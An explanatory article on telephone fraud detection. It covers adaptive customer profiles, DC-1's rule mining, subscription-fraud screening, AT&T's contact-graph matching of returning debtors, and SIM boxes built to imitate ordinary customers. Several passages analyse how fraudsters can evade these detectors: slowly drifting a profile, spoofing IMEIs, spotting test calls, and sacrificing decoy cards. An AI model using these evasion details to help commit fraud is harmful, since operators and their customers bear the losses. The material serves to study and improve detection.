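Customers' habits change, so the software has to keep each profile up to date. Both groups used an exponentially weighted moving average. If *w* is the weight on the newest data, then

new profile = *w* × newest data + (1 − *w*) × old profile

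Suppose a customer's profile has an average of 5 minutes of calls a night, *w* is 0.15, and the customer talks for 15 minutes tonight. The new average is 0.15 × 15 + 0.85 × 5, or 6.5 minutes. Each update multiplies the weight of earlier calls by 1 − *w*, so their influence fades gradually and the software never has to retrieve them.

| Weight on newest data (*w*) | Weight of the same data after 10 updates | Updates until its weight is below 0.1% |
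|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 149 |
| 0.05 | 3.0% | 77 |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 31 |
| 0.50 | 0.05% | 9 |
| 0.85 | Under 0.001% | 4 |

The 2009 draft by Becker and colleagues uses θ inconsistently. In its formula, θ is the weight on new data, but in its example, with daily updates and θ = 0.85, data fade to 0.1% after 30 days. This is roughly right if 0.85 is the weight on the old profile, which makes *w* 0.15. If 0.85 were the weight on new data, the data would fade that much in four days. The confusion may come from earlier work at AT&T. *Building an Effective Representation for Dynamic Networks* (Hill, Agarwal and colleagues, 2005) used θ for the weight on old data, and Volinsky co-wrote both papers.

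AT&T could update a profile once a day or after every call. Updating after every call is faster, but new calls on a busy line would soon overwrite its history. AT&T therefore divided *w* by the base-2 logarithm of the line's calls per week. If *w* starts at 0.2, a line that makes 16 calls a week gets a *w* of 0.05 and replaces half its profile in 14 calls, or about six days. A line that makes 1,024 calls a week gets 0.02 and replaces half its profile in 35 calls, or less than six hours. Even with this correction, the profile of a very busy line would mostly describe the last day or so.

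Hill and colleagues suggest choosing the weight that best predicts what the customer will do next. This test is sensible for honest customers, but it doesn't measure whether somebody could deliberately steer the profile.

### Changing a profile slowly

To keep fraud out of a customer's profile, Cahill and colleagues exclude calls with high scores and include those with negative scores. Calls with small positive scores could be subtle fraud or a slight change in the customer's habits, so the software includes some of them at random, with a probability that falls as the score rises.

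One ambiguous call can substantially change a customer's profile. Suppose that 5% of a customer's calls are long, compared with 10% of fraudulent calls. A long call scores log 2, or about 0.7, which might be low enough for the software to add it to the profile. If it does, and *w* is 0.05, the share of long calls in the profile rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the next long call scores almost zero. Short calls lower the share again, but it takes about 14 of them to halve it.

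Judging by how profiles are updated, a fraudster could shift one by changing behaviour slowly, but Becker and colleagues don't report a case of anyone doing this deliberately.

For the customer who averages 5 minutes a night, the software might accept any total up to 3 minutes above the average. If a fraudster on the line brings the total to exactly that limit every night, and *w* is 0.15, the average rises by 0.45 minutes a night and reaches 18.5 minutes after 30 nights. The limit has then risen from 8 minutes to 21.5, so a 20-minute night passes as normal.

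*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves a general version of this for a detector of attacks on computer networks. The detector also keeps a moving average and rejects anything too far from it. An attacker who supplies all the data can move the average as far as they like, and the distance grows in proportion to the number of items they send. If the average covers the last 100 items, moving it by five times the permitted distance takes 500 items. If the detector instead starts with 100 items and gives equal weight to everything it has ever received, the same shift takes at least 14,700 items, but the detector also becomes slower and slower to follow honest changes.

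The attacker can do much less when others supply part of the data. If *v* is the attacker's share, the average shifts on balance by no more than *v* / (1 − *v*) times the permitted distance, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the data can shift it by up to a quarter of that distance, and one who supplies nine-tenths by up to nine times that distance. These are worst cases, because Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker always knows exactly where the average is. For this result, they also assume the detector accepts all the honest data.

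If the same holds for telephones, a customer who calls often is partly protected, because their own calls keep moving the profile back toward their normal usage. Someone who steals a rarely used line would have more control over its profile, although the thief's calls would stand out more at first. In subscription fraud, the account has no legitimate calls to offset the fraudster's effect on the profile.

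Some systems compare two profiles of the same customer. *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, by Burge and Shawe-Taylor, describes one that was tested on records from the British operator Vodafone. It keeps a short-term profile with a *w* of 0.1 and a long-term one with a *w* of 0.02, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. A sudden change opens a gap because the short-term profile moves first, but a slow change moves both. If each profile held a simple average of call length, and calls grew steadily longer, the gap would settle at about 50 times the increase per call. If the alarm went off at a 10-minute gap, a fraudster could make each call nearly 12 seconds longer than the last without triggering it.

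In an early trial, this system caught 75% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged 4% of the valid subscribers. Vodafone had already caught every fraudster in the trial because their calls overlapped with the customers' own, so the trial does not show how well the system finds fraud that simpler checks miss.

### Why single calls were not enough

All these systems need someone to decide which habits to record. Becker and colleagues chose them using their knowledge of telephone traffic. Fawcett and Provost wanted a program to find the useful features in records of past cloning, so that the operator could build a new detector quickly when fraudsters changed their methods. They called their system DC-1, for "detector constructor".

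Fawcett and Provost first tried training a program to classify each call as fraudulent or legitimate, but it did not work well. One problem was that the same call can be normal for one customer and suspicious for another. They imagine that half of an operator's customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and that thieves use clones of the New York phones in Los Angeles and clones of the Los Angeles phones in New York. In the combined records, fraudulent calls would come equally from both cities, so location would seem useless for detecting fraud, even though it would reveal the fraud for any one customer.

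The other problem was that people's calls vary a great deal. Honest customers sometimes make calls that look suspicious, so any rule broad enough to catch much of the fraud also flagged too many legitimate calls. The two best classifiers contained 1,054 and 1,861 rules. Each had rules that applied to only about 60% of the calls in a test set, and classified about 75% of those correctly. Fawcett and Provost therefore judged an account's calls a whole day at a time (an "account-day") and compared each day with that account's own past.

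### How DC-1 builds a detector

DC-1 begins with accounts that thieves have already cloned. Each call is marked as fraudulent or legitimate, based on the operator's records of calls it had credited back to customers. The program searches each account separately for rules that distinguish the two kinds of call. In one account, for example, a night call from the Bronx has an estimated 89% probability of being fraudulent. Searching each account separately avoids the New York and Los Angeles problem.

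Many of these rules describe one thief on one account. A rule about Saturday calls of less than 47 seconds from Freehold, New Jersey, is unlikely to help with other cases. DC-1 therefore counts how many accounts produced each rule. It then goes through the accounts and picks the most widespread rules for each one, until every account has enough rules. In the experiment, 3,630 rules applied to at least two accounts, and this selection reduced them to 99.

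A selected rule may still be useless for a particular customer. Night calls from the Bronx are suspicious for someone in Hartford, Connecticut, but not for someone who lives in the Bronx. DC-1 deals with this by turning each rule into "monitors", which measure how far a day's calls depart from the customer's normal use. One kind records the largest number of matching calls on any day in an initial period, and outputs 1 if a later day exceeds it. The other kind records the average minutes of matching calls and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from day to day. Its output is

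score = (today's minutes − average) / standard deviation

or zero if today's minutes are not above the average.

In Fawcett and Provost's example, a customer calls from the Bronx for an average of 5 minutes a night, with a standard deviation of 2. A night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5, and a night with 3 minutes scores zero. If another customer averaged 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 6, the same 15 minutes would score only 0.5. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) also describes a customer who has never called from the South Bronx at night, so the average and standard deviation are both zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the monitor outputs the number of minutes instead.

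The last step is to combine the monitors. DC-1 had 198, two for each of the 99 rules. It kept the 11 that worked best together and learned a weight for each from account-days already labeled honest or fraudulent. To classify a new day, it multiplies each monitor's score by its weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. More complex neural networks fitted the training data better but did worse on new accounts.

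In the experiment, DC-1 built a profile of each customer's normal use from 30 days known to be free of fraud, and did not update it afterwards. A fraudster could not have shifted these profiles gradually, as they might with AT&T's, but an honest customer whose habits changed would have kept causing false alarms until the operator measured their use again.

### What the detectors cost

Fawcett and Provost used four months of calls from the New York area. They learned the rules from 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls, and used about 3,600 other accounts to train and test the detectors. Each test covered 5,000 account-days, 20% of which contained fraud. They ran the test ten times with different random selections of accounts, keeping the training and test accounts separate each time.

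The detectors were judged mainly by cost. A false alarm cost $5 in analyst time, and missed fraud cost $0.40 per minute of calls. Each detector's threshold was set once for the best accuracy and once for the lowest cost, and the table gives both results.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost per 5,000 account-days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 |
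| Overlapping calls and travel speed | 82% | $17,578 |
| Single-call rules, compared with each customer's past | 88% | $8,611 to $8,686 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor | 89% | $7,940 |
| Total usage, compared with each customer's past | 88% | $6,938 |
| Hand-built system | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and hand-built system combined | 92% | $5,078 |

The checks for overlapping calls and travel speed performed poorly, which surprised Fawcett and Provost because the industry considered these simple checks reliable. Early versions gave false alarms when a call dropped and reconnected through a neighbouring cell whose clock was slightly different. After Fawcett and Provost corrected for this, most alarms were correct, but the checks missed most of the fraud and saved only 3% compared with doing nothing.

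The checks work only if the customer and the thief call at nearly the same time. In a made-up example from Fawcett and Provost, a thief in Boston calls at 1:50 in the morning, and the customer next calls from a New York suburb at 11:23. One person could easily have travelled the 200 miles between the two calls. An analyst would still notice the fraud at once, because this customer normally calls from around New York during the day.

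The hand-built system combined 13 methods, including the overlap and speed checks, lists of numbers that thieves had called and lists of cell sites with a lot of fraud. DC-1 cost 18% less, a difference of $1,154. Both results varied by about $500 from one run to the next, so the difference is probably real, but it isn't large. DC-1's greater advantage may be speed. The hand-built system took people several months to build, while DC-1 took several hours of computing, so an operator could rebuild DC-1 much more often.

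Looking for an unusual jump in total usage did nearly as well as the hand-built system, so most of the savings came from comparing customers with their own past, and the choice of features added less. But customers whose usage jumps are often an operator's best, and annoying them may cost more than the $5 used in the calculation.

All these costs depend on fraud making up 20% of account-days, far more than an operator would normally see. Cahill and colleagues treat fraud on 4% to 6% of accounts a year as typical, and warn that detectors often look better when tested with more fraud. If 5% of accounts suffer fraud in a year and each case lasts ten days, fraud affects about 0.14% of account-days. Fawcett and Provost also tested DC-1 with less fraud, but even their lowest level, 1%, was about seven times that rate.

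The difference matters because a detector is worth using only if its false alarms cost less than the fraud it stops. In the test, an average day of missed fraud cost $18.11, or about 45 minutes of calls. With 1,000 days of fraud, the operator stood to lose $18,111, enough to pay for more than 3,600 false alarms. At the more realistic rate, 5,000 account-days would contain seven days of fraud and $127 of losses, enough to pay for 25 false alarms. Even a detector that caught every case could then raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 200 honest account-days.

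## Subscription fraud and the tracing of returning customers

A customer profile is of little use against subscription fraud, because the account has no history of legitimate use. AT&T's software used each new number's first two calls to choose a starting profile from a ready-made set. A fraudster who began with two long calls abroad would presumably get a profile in which such calls were normal. Similar calls later would then raise little suspicion, even if they resembled known fraud.

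### Back to false names

Melba Martin, who managed fraud control at BellSouth Cellular, told a 1997 conference that "We've come full circle". Gregson reported from the conference that American mobile operators had first faced subscription fraud, until fraudsters found cloning easier, and that fraudsters were now returning to subscription fraud.

The operators' growth helped fraudsters. Operators were hiring staff quickly, paying sales commissions and selling phones through mass-market shops. Some let customers activate a phone over the air without showing identification. Sprint Spectrum did this when it launched in Washington, D.C., and lost a lot of money, according to RCR Wireless' *Subscriber Fraud Is Latest Theft Tool*. Bob Holliday, a former police officer hired to manage the problem, found a room full of returned mail. Gregson (1998), in *Organized Crime Double-Dips with Subscription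 Fraud*, adds that criminals took advantage while operators were busy preparing their billing systems for the year 2000.

By 1998 subscription fraud made up half of the industry's recorded fraud losses. In Gregson (2001), *Fraud finds new face in identification theft*, Martin Gomez of Subex, which sold fraud-detection systems, called subscription fraud "nine-tenths of the battle" in mobile telephony.

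These shares don't prove that subscription fraud had grown. If cloning costs $500 million a year and subscription fraud $75 million, a fall in cloning to $75 million raises subscription fraud's share from 13% to 50%, even if subscription fraud stays the same. Tom McClure of the CTIA did expect subscription fraud to grow in 1999, by about enough to offset the continuing fall in cloning. But he had also warned that recorded losses would rise simply because operators were starting to measure them, as had happened with cloning. Total fraud losses were uncertain too. RCR Wireless (1998) quotes two forecasts for that year, one of just under $200 million from the CTIA and one of $450 million from the head of fraud prevention at AirTouch, a large operator.

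### Checks at sign-up

Operators began asking new customers for photo identification, a signature and a credit check. They also sent welcome letters and cut off the service if a letter came back or the person at the address knew nothing about the account. Some called new customers within 48 hours. An identity thief could pass this check by giving their own number, though McClure thought many thieves were reluctant to give a landline, which was easier to trace. The operator Omnipoint checked whether the directory listed the applicant's home number under the same name and address.

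A check usually cost between 50 cents and $1, but the price ranged from 5 cents to $17 depending on how many databases the operator consulted. If 2% of applicants are fraudsters and a $1 check catches half of them, the operator spends $100 for each one it catches. That is cheap if the fraudster would otherwise run up two or three months of unpaid international calls.

Operators also shared information about bad applicants. According to RCR Wireless, by 1995 Lightbridge was running an "intercarrier negative file" for 25 operators in 424 American markets. Its software looked for partial matches between applications, so an operator could learn that another had already reported the same person.

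A shared list can only contain identities that somebody has already misused. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a talk about AT&T's methods, Pregibon (2004) points out that a stolen identity may come with the victim's good credit record. According to Becker and colleagues, some returning debtors got past the sales staff without stealing an identity, sometimes just by rearranging a few letters of their names.

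### A screening test in Chile

In *Subscription Fraud Prevention in Telecommunications using Fuzzy Rules and Neural Networks* (2005), Estévez, Held and Perez tested how much an operator could learn from an application before installing the line. They used a large Chilean telephone company's records of 12,805 lines installed in late 2001 and another 1,523 lines that the company had blocked. They followed the new lines for at least a year to see which customers paid.

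An expert classified 672 subscribers by hand as normal customers, insolvent customers, subscription fraudsters or other fraudsters. The researchers then wrote rules that reproduced these classifications from payment histories and other account records, and applied the rules to the remaining subscribers. By this measure, 2.2% of the new subscribers were subscription fraudsters.

Next, they trained a neural network to find the fraudsters using only what the company could know at sign-up, including unpaid debts to banks and shops, other lines at the same address, and the contact number on the application. In a test on 4,216 subscribers, the network identified 56.2% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged 2.4% of everyone else. If 2% of applicants are fraudsters, the company would have to examine 3.5% of all applicants to find that share of the fraudsters.

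Among 1,000 applicants, 20 of them fraudsters, the network would flag about 11 of the fraudsters and 24 of the others, so about a third of its alerts would be correct. That may justify asking flagged applicants for a deposit, but refusing them all would turn away about two legitimate applicants for each fraudster.

Most of the false alarms were insolvent customers, and a third of those had never paid a bill, although their usage was typical of a household. Estévez and colleagues suggest that these cases could count as a kind of subscription fraud, which would mean the network performed better than its score indicates. They report no test on later applicants, who might have changed their methods, but they warn that any fraud system can quickly become obsolete.

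The contact number on the application was especially revealing. In one case, it linked seven frauds committed between January and March 2002. Before the company blocked each line, the fraudster gave its number as the contact when ordering the next one. An application that seemed acceptable by itself became suspicious once the company knew who had used its contact number.

### Keeping track of contacts

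AT&T looked for similar links in the calls themselves. *Communities of Interest* (Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky, 2001) treats the telephone network as a graph in which each number is a point and calls between two numbers form a line. A number's "community of interest" is the small part of the graph around it.

Each day, the software added up the calls between every pair of numbers. For each number it kept the nine strongest incoming and nine strongest outgoing contacts, and combined the rest into an entry called "other". Nine was enough for most residential long-distance accounts. Dropping the weaker contacts saved space and removed wrong numbers and one-off calls, which are very common. In 22 weeks of records from AT&T's calling-card service, Pregibon found that 95% of the pairs had been in contact on six days or fewer.

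The software updated these lists with the same kind of moving average that AT&T used for customer profiles. If the weight on the newest data is 0.15 and a customer talks to a new contact for 10 minutes today, that contact gets a weight of 1.5. The weakest contact on the list, with a weight of, say, 0.2, then drops into "other", and its number stays off the list until the customer calls it often enough to bring it back.

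At this setting, an hour-long call takes about a month to fade away. AT&T chose that period partly because it could reassign a disconnected number within a month, and didn't want to mix the new owner's contacts with the old owner's.

The software found the contacts of a customer's contacts by looking up each contact's own list, which took less than a second. AT&T rarely went further than two steps, because the graph filled up with irrelevant numbers.

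### Guilt by association

AT&T used these lists to score new accounts by their links to known fraud, a method its researchers called "guilt by association". The software waited seven days for a new account to build up contacts. It then counted the numbers around the account that analysts had recently identified as fraudulent, and ranked the accounts with the most such numbers first for investigation.

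In a trial with 105 cases, analysts judged that about six of the 13 accounts linked to six fraudulent numbers were themselves fraudulent (about 45%), as were about five of the six accounts linked to about nine such numbers (over 80%). These groups are small, but across the whole trial, accounts with more such links were generally more likely to be fraudulent. Checking these links saved considerable time, since AT&T normally waited 60 to 90 days before acting against a new customer who didn't pay.

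The lists also helped AT&T deal with adult chat line owners who kept returning under new names. An owner would pose as a flower shop or candy store, perhaps guarantee the account with a stolen credit card, and order a toll-free number that connected to the chat line. The subscriber pays for calls to a toll-free number, so the chat line's customers called for free, and the owner never paid the bill. When AT&T shut the number down, it had no real name to pursue, and the owner could start again.

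But to stay in business, the owner had to give the new number to the old customers. Becker and colleagues found the next fraudulent line by watching whom those customers called. Replacing the whole clientele would have been much harder for the owner than inventing another flower shop.

### Matching new accounts to old debtors

AT&T applied the same idea to individual customers with its Repetitive Debtors Database. When it disconnected someone for not paying, it stored that account's contact list. It then compared new accounts' lists with the stored ones to find people who had changed their name and number but still called the same friends and relatives.

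Hill and colleagues tested two ways to measure the overlap. The one that worked better uses each contact's share of an account's calls. If a contact has a share *a* of the closed account's calls and a share *b* of the new account's, then

similarity = sum of √(*a* × *b*) over all shared contacts

Two accounts with the same contacts in the same proportions score 1, and two with no contacts in common score 0.

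| Contact | Closed account (*a*) | New account (*b*) | √(*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 40% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Friend abroad | 20% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Mail-order retailer | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Numbers not shared | 30% | 35% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.60** |

Calls to the retailer are weak evidence, because thousands of unconnected people make them. Pregibon contrasts the clothing company Lands' End with a number in Yemen that nobody else calls. Cortes and colleagues therefore accounted for how many people called each shared number. If the software in the example ignored the retailer, the score would still be 0.50, but a stranger who shared only the retailer would score zero.

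For comparison, Hill and colleagues examined pairs that AT&T's working system had flagged as suspicious. With the settings then in use, the pairs that analysts confirmed as fraud had an average similarity of 0.37, and the others averaged 0.12.

Becker and colleagues say that the database "drastically improved the amount of fraud detected", but they give no detection rates from before or after. The nearest thing to a published result comes from one week in November 2004, when the system picked out 412 pairs and analysts judged 217 of them, or 53%, to be fraud. That is high precision for live fraud detection, but it doesn't show how many returning debtors the system missed. The verdicts also weren't fully independent of the system, because analysts paid close attention to the shared contacts as well as telephoning customers and checking their backgrounds.

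Hill and colleagues found that keeping 20 to 40 contacts, and letting them fade more slowly, improved the ranking. The chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent pair scored higher than a legitimate one rose from 78.5% to 83.1%. They expected this to catch only a few more frauds a week.

### Innocent contacts and missing ones

People can share contacts with a fraudster for innocent reasons. For example, a debtor's spouse or flatmate may call many of the same people. In AT&T's trial, more than half of the accounts with six fraudulent numbers around them were legitimate.

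A single link is much weaker evidence. In a comment under Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, a reader supposes that 1 person in 1,000 is a criminal, and that 60% of criminals and 15% of everyone else are within two steps of a known criminal. Flagging everyone within two steps would then pick out about 250 innocent people for every criminal. AT&T reduced this problem by ranking accounts and having analysts investigate them before anyone cut off service.

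Contact lists can also be used for more than fraud detection. According to Princeton CITP, the FBI asked several telephone companies to analyse Americans' calls for communities of interest. Verizon refused, saying it lacked the technology, but AT&T did not refuse. AT&T had to keep a contact list for every number on its network to find a few returning debtors, so the lists mostly covered people nobody suspected of anything.

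Even so, the lists were incomplete because AT&T mainly carried long-distance calls. If Pregibon and a brother in the same town each phoned their parents in Ohio, AT&T could see both calls, but it couldn't see the brothers calling each other. A new customer who made few long-distance calls might have almost no contacts to compare after a week. A week could also be too long to wait, since the first line in the Chilean chain lasted only two days before the company blocked it.

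The method relies on people changing their friends less often than their telephones. A fraudster could get round it by using the fraudulent lines only to sell calls to strangers and making personal calls on another phone. The fraudulent lines would then show the buyers' contacts, and any two lines would look unrelated unless the same people bought calls on both. Someone who buys identities or SIM cards in bulk can also discard each one before it builds up a recognisable list of contacts. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that fraudsters may learn how the system works and change their behaviour, but tuned it on a random sample of customers.

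A graph can sometimes expose a group of accounts even when none has a link to known fraud. *CallMine* (2023) describes a group of callers, none of them labelled as fraudulent, who were nearly all ringing the same set of non-working numbers. This pattern was clearly abnormal and gave investigators a lead, but it could not by itself establish what the callers were doing.

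## SIM boxes that imitate ordinary customers

People who run SIM boxes usually pay for their calls, so credit checks and unpaid bills reveal little about them. Early boxes could be detected because they behaved like machines. Telephone companies built detectors for this behavior, and manufacturers responded with equipment that makes each SIM card appear to belong to an ordinary customer.

### Why diverted calls pay

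SIM boxes have legitimate uses. GSMA's *Use of SIM Boxes to bypass interconnect communications* (2023), a guide from the mobile operators' trade association with text dating from 2015, explains that these gateways originally connected fixed telephones to a mobile network in places without landlines, such as building sites.

When fraudsters use a SIM box to deliver a diverted international call, the recipient sees the SIM card's number instead of the caller's. In the earlier example, the termination fee was 40 cents and the local price was 5 cents, so the transit operator and whoever ran the box had 35 cents to share from each call.

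The fraudsters also have to buy the card. If *n* is the number of calls it carries before the operator blocks it, *f* the termination fee, *p* the local price and *c* the cost of the card, then

profit per card = *n*(*f* − *p*) − *c*

A card that costs $3.50 pays for itself after ten calls. If the termination fee were cut to 10 cents, the card would need to carry 70 calls, so operators and regulators can also fight the fraud by narrowing the gap between the termination fee and the price of a local call. A detector limits how many calls each card carries, but it has to act quickly. According to GSMA, fraudsters throw away some low-credit prepaid cards within 30 minutes, long before a detector that studies a full day of calls could block them.

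Which operator loses money depends on the card. If the card and the recipient belong to the same network, that network receives 5 cents instead of 40. If they belong to different networks, the card's operator collects the local price but may owe the recipient's operator more than that for completing the call. A box can also occupy much of a cell's capacity from early morning until late at night, so customers nearby may be unable to make calls, even to the emergency services.

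*Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) reports that fraudsters divert up to 70% of incoming international calls in some developing countries. It cites an industry estimate of $3.11 billion in annual losses, from the Communications Fraud Control Association's 2021 survey. Subex quotes $5.06 billion from the 2023 survey. Both figures must involve a lot of guesswork, because a successfully diverted call appears in the recipient's network as an ordinary local call.

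### A machine among customers

The SIM cards in a crude SIM box make many calls but receive almost none, send no texts, use no mobile data and never leave the cell where the box stands. GSMA lists all of these patterns as common reasons to raise an alert.

The best-known detector built on such signs comes from *Analysis and Detection of SIMbox Fraud in Mobility Networks* (2014), by Murynets, Zabarankin and colleagues at AT&T and the Stevens Institute of Technology. They used a large American operator's records of 500 SIM-box devices that its fraud department had investigated and shut down, and of about 93,000 legitimate accounts. From a week of calls they calculated 48 features for each device, including how many cells it used, how many of its calls were international and how many SIM cards it had operated.

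Network probes, which telephone companies use to measure service quality, were the hardest devices to tell apart from SIM boxes. Probes also make many automatic calls to different people, and some use more SIM cards than a SIM box does. But they connect from many more places and make fewer international calls.

Murynets and colleagues trained three classifiers on two-thirds of the accounts and combined their predictions. The combined classifier was 99.95% accurate on the remaining third. It wrongly flagged only 0.01% of legitimate accounts but missed 9% of the SIM boxes.

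The accuracy figure sounds better than it is because SIM boxes were rare in the test data. The third of the data used for testing contained roughly 170 SIM boxes and 31,600 legitimate accounts, so a program that called every account legitimate would have been 99.5% accurate. The legitimate accounts were also mostly easy cases. They came from monthly family plans, companies and probes, and included no ordinary prepaid customers.

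The researchers first discarded every device that had used fewer than ten SIM cards. This removed 99.98% of active accounts and left few enough to run the detector on the whole network. The operator's fraud department confirmed that the detector found new SIM boxes, though the study doesn't report how many.

This first step relied on the IMEI, the serial number that every mobile device reports to the network. The network cannot check that the number is genuine. If a box reports a different IMEI with each card, it looks like many phones with one card each, and the filter discards it before it reaches the classifiers.

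Kouam and colleagues found only 15 methods for detecting SIM boxes published since 2011. Nine of the studies that used call records reported their accuracy, which was above 99% in four and as low as 83% in others. One early study reached 98.7% on 6,415 subscribers who all used the same cell. The studies used private data and seldom described how the fraudulent cards behaved, so a high score could mean either that the detector was good or that the SIM boxes were crude.

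### How the boxes came to resemble customers

SIM box makers dealt with the signs of fraud one at a time. To hide the high call volume, a box can spread its calls across more cards and rest each card for part of the day. To hide the lack of incoming calls, its cards can call and text each other, and they can also use mobile data. The network handles these as real calls and messages, and its records show that a customer received a call but not whether a person answered it.

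Movement was harder to fake because a SIM box is bulky and needs an internet connection. Some fraudsters now keep their SIM cards in one place and connect them over the internet to radios in several others. When a card switches from a radio in one district to a radio in another, it appears to have travelled between them.

When an operator caught one SIM card, it could once block every other card that had used the same device. Changing the IMEI hides that connection. GSMA describes equipment that reports a new IMEI for every card, and sometimes for every call. Fraudsters may also have several people buy the cards, which makes it harder to find a common owner.

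To learn how far this imitation had gone, Kouam and colleagues reviewed all 94 appliances they could find online, from 12 manufacturers. They read the manuals, 1,212 blog posts and 66 video tutorials, and bought five appliances to try. The options could be combined in about 345.6 million ways, but many of these combinations must be nearly identical, so the number is a poor measure of how good the imitation is. It matters more that the options are built in, so fraudsters don't need to know how to program them. One online service that helps people run SIM boxes had more than 2,000 fraudsters as customers, in over 31 countries.

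### A simulated contest

Kouam and colleagues then tested the imitation against the published detection methods. They used a simulation because operators rarely share data on real SIM boxes.

For the honest customers, the researchers used a month of real calls, texts and data sessions from a large operator. Removing people who had contacted customers of other networks left about 21,000 users. The records didn't include locations, so the researchers simulated each user's journeys between home, work and other places in Helsinki.

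Each added SIM box followed one of five models. The first was naive and only passed on calls. The next three each imitated one aspect of human behaviour: activity pattern, movement, or range of contacts. The fifth imitated all three. The boxes had 50, 100, 150 or 200 SIM cards and tried to divert either 3% or 12% of incoming international calls.

The detectors also varied, using one of four types of classifier and one of four sets of features to examine either a day or a week of records. Altogether this made 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 1,280 scenarios.

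The table shows each classifier's recall after one day of observation, using all the features. In these scenarios, the boxes diverted 3% of international calls.

| Classifier | 50 cards, naive | 50 cards, full imitation | 200 cards, naive | 200 cards, full imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
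| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.96 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

With 50 cards, every classifier found at least 94% of the naive ones and none of those that fully imitated ordinary customers. With 200 cards, the classifiers differed widely. The random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, found 64% of the imitators, and 82% of its alerts were correct. The neural network found 16%, and only 21% of its alerts were correct, so it flagged almost four honest customers for each fraudulent card it caught.

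The larger group was easier to find, possibly because the smaller group's 50 cards among 21,000 customers gave the classifiers very few examples of fraud to learn from.

Imitating only one aspect of customer behaviour worked much less well. Cards that copied human activity but stayed in one place could escape detection in small numbers, but large numbers stood out because they crowded into the same cell. Copying only the range of contacts barely helped. Movement was the most useful behaviour for telling fraudulent cards from real customers, though earlier detectors had made relatively little use of it.

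Kouam and colleagues tuned the classifiers separately for each scenario, so the fall from 0.94 to 0 reflects a difference between two kinds of fraud, not a change in one detector over time. The results therefore don't show how quickly a detector loses accuracy in use. The simulation also doesn't show how many real SIM boxes use full imitation, or how well they do it.

The simulation also gave the fraudsters some advantages. The researchers set the boxes' behaviour using statistics from the honest customers' records, which a real fraudster would not normally have. They also used the same mathematical model of daily travel for the customers and the moving boxes, but real people's movements might be harder to copy. The zeros in the table are therefore best read as what a very well-informed imitator could achieve against a detector that sees one day of records.

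### What full imitation costs

Even in the simulation, a SIM box that fully imitated ordinary customers rejected most of the international calls it was supposed to carry, because its cards didn't work at night and could make only so many calls a day. Kouam and colleagues concluded that this kind of fraud could be profitable only in the long term.

Imitating customers' movement was expensive too. The simulation had the boxes travel by car between homes and workplaces, rather than use the cheap method of connecting a card to distant radios. Each gateway held only two cards so that the cards wouldn't move as a crowd, which means 50 cards need 25 travelling gateways and 200 cards need 100.

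A rough calculation suggests that these boxes would earn little. When they tried to divert 3% of calls, one call arrived about every seven minutes, or 206 a day. At 35 cents each, these calls would bring in $72 a day. If the boxes refused 60% of them, the fraudsters would earn about $29 a day, from which they would have to pay for 50 cards, 25 gateways and the cars to move them. The scheme would be worthwhile only if the price gap were much larger or moving the equipment were much cheaper.

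Much like a usage threshold, a detector can therefore limit the fraud even if it never catches the imitators. Kouam and colleagues think fraudsters would do better to use a very large number of SIM cards than to imitate customers elaborately. They recommend stricter control over who can get SIM cards and closer attention to new ones.

Against full imitation with 200 cards, both the random forest and the neural network also did better with a week of records than with a day, and the neural network improved substantially after five days. It is harder for a fraudster to keep up a believable routine for a week than for a day.

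But the fraudsters may not need a week. In the earlier example, a $3.50 card broke even after ten calls. That takes two and a half days if the card makes four calls a day to avoid notice, but less than five hours if it makes 50 a day, and the fraudsters can then throw it away before a slower detector has enough data. An operator therefore needs quick checks to catch cards used heavily for a short time, and longer observation to find those that imitate customers.

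### Test calls and sacrificed cards

An operator can also look for SIM boxes without studying anyone's behaviour, by placing a call from abroad to one of its own numbers and checking which number the call appears to come from. If a call from Paris reaches a test phone in Nairobi from a Kenyan mobile number, somebody has diverted it through a SIM box, and that number belongs to one of the SIM cards in the box.

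GSMA describes another version for transit operators that want to check the companies they pass calls to. Some test numbers accept calls only through a proper connection between networks, so an ordinary SIM card cannot reach them. If a call to one of these numbers fails, the company that was passed the call may be using a SIM box.

Test calls give much stronger evidence than an unusual calling pattern, but each one samples only one route at one moment. If fraudsters divert 3% of incoming calls, about 30 of 1,000 randomly placed test calls will go through a SIM box, and some of those may expose the same card. Operators can place test calls from landlines, mobile phones, calling cards and internet services to cover more routes.

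Fraudsters also look for the test calls. GSMA warns that if a testing system has no countermeasures, they will probably soon discover which calls are tests and avoid them. It doesn't explain how, but test numbers presumably stand out, as crude SIM boxes do, because they behave like machines. For example, a test number might receive short calls from many countries and have few of the regular contacts that a person has. To keep its tests secret, the operator would then have to make its test numbers look like those of ordinary customers.

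Some fraudsters reportedly let the operator catch certain SIM cards on purpose. They leave a group of poorly disguised cards where test calls will find them, while the better-disguised cards keep working. Kouam and colleagues repeat this claim from a 2015 white paper by LATRO Services. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is second-hand, and LATRO has an interest in making test calls look inadequate because it promotes a different method of detection.

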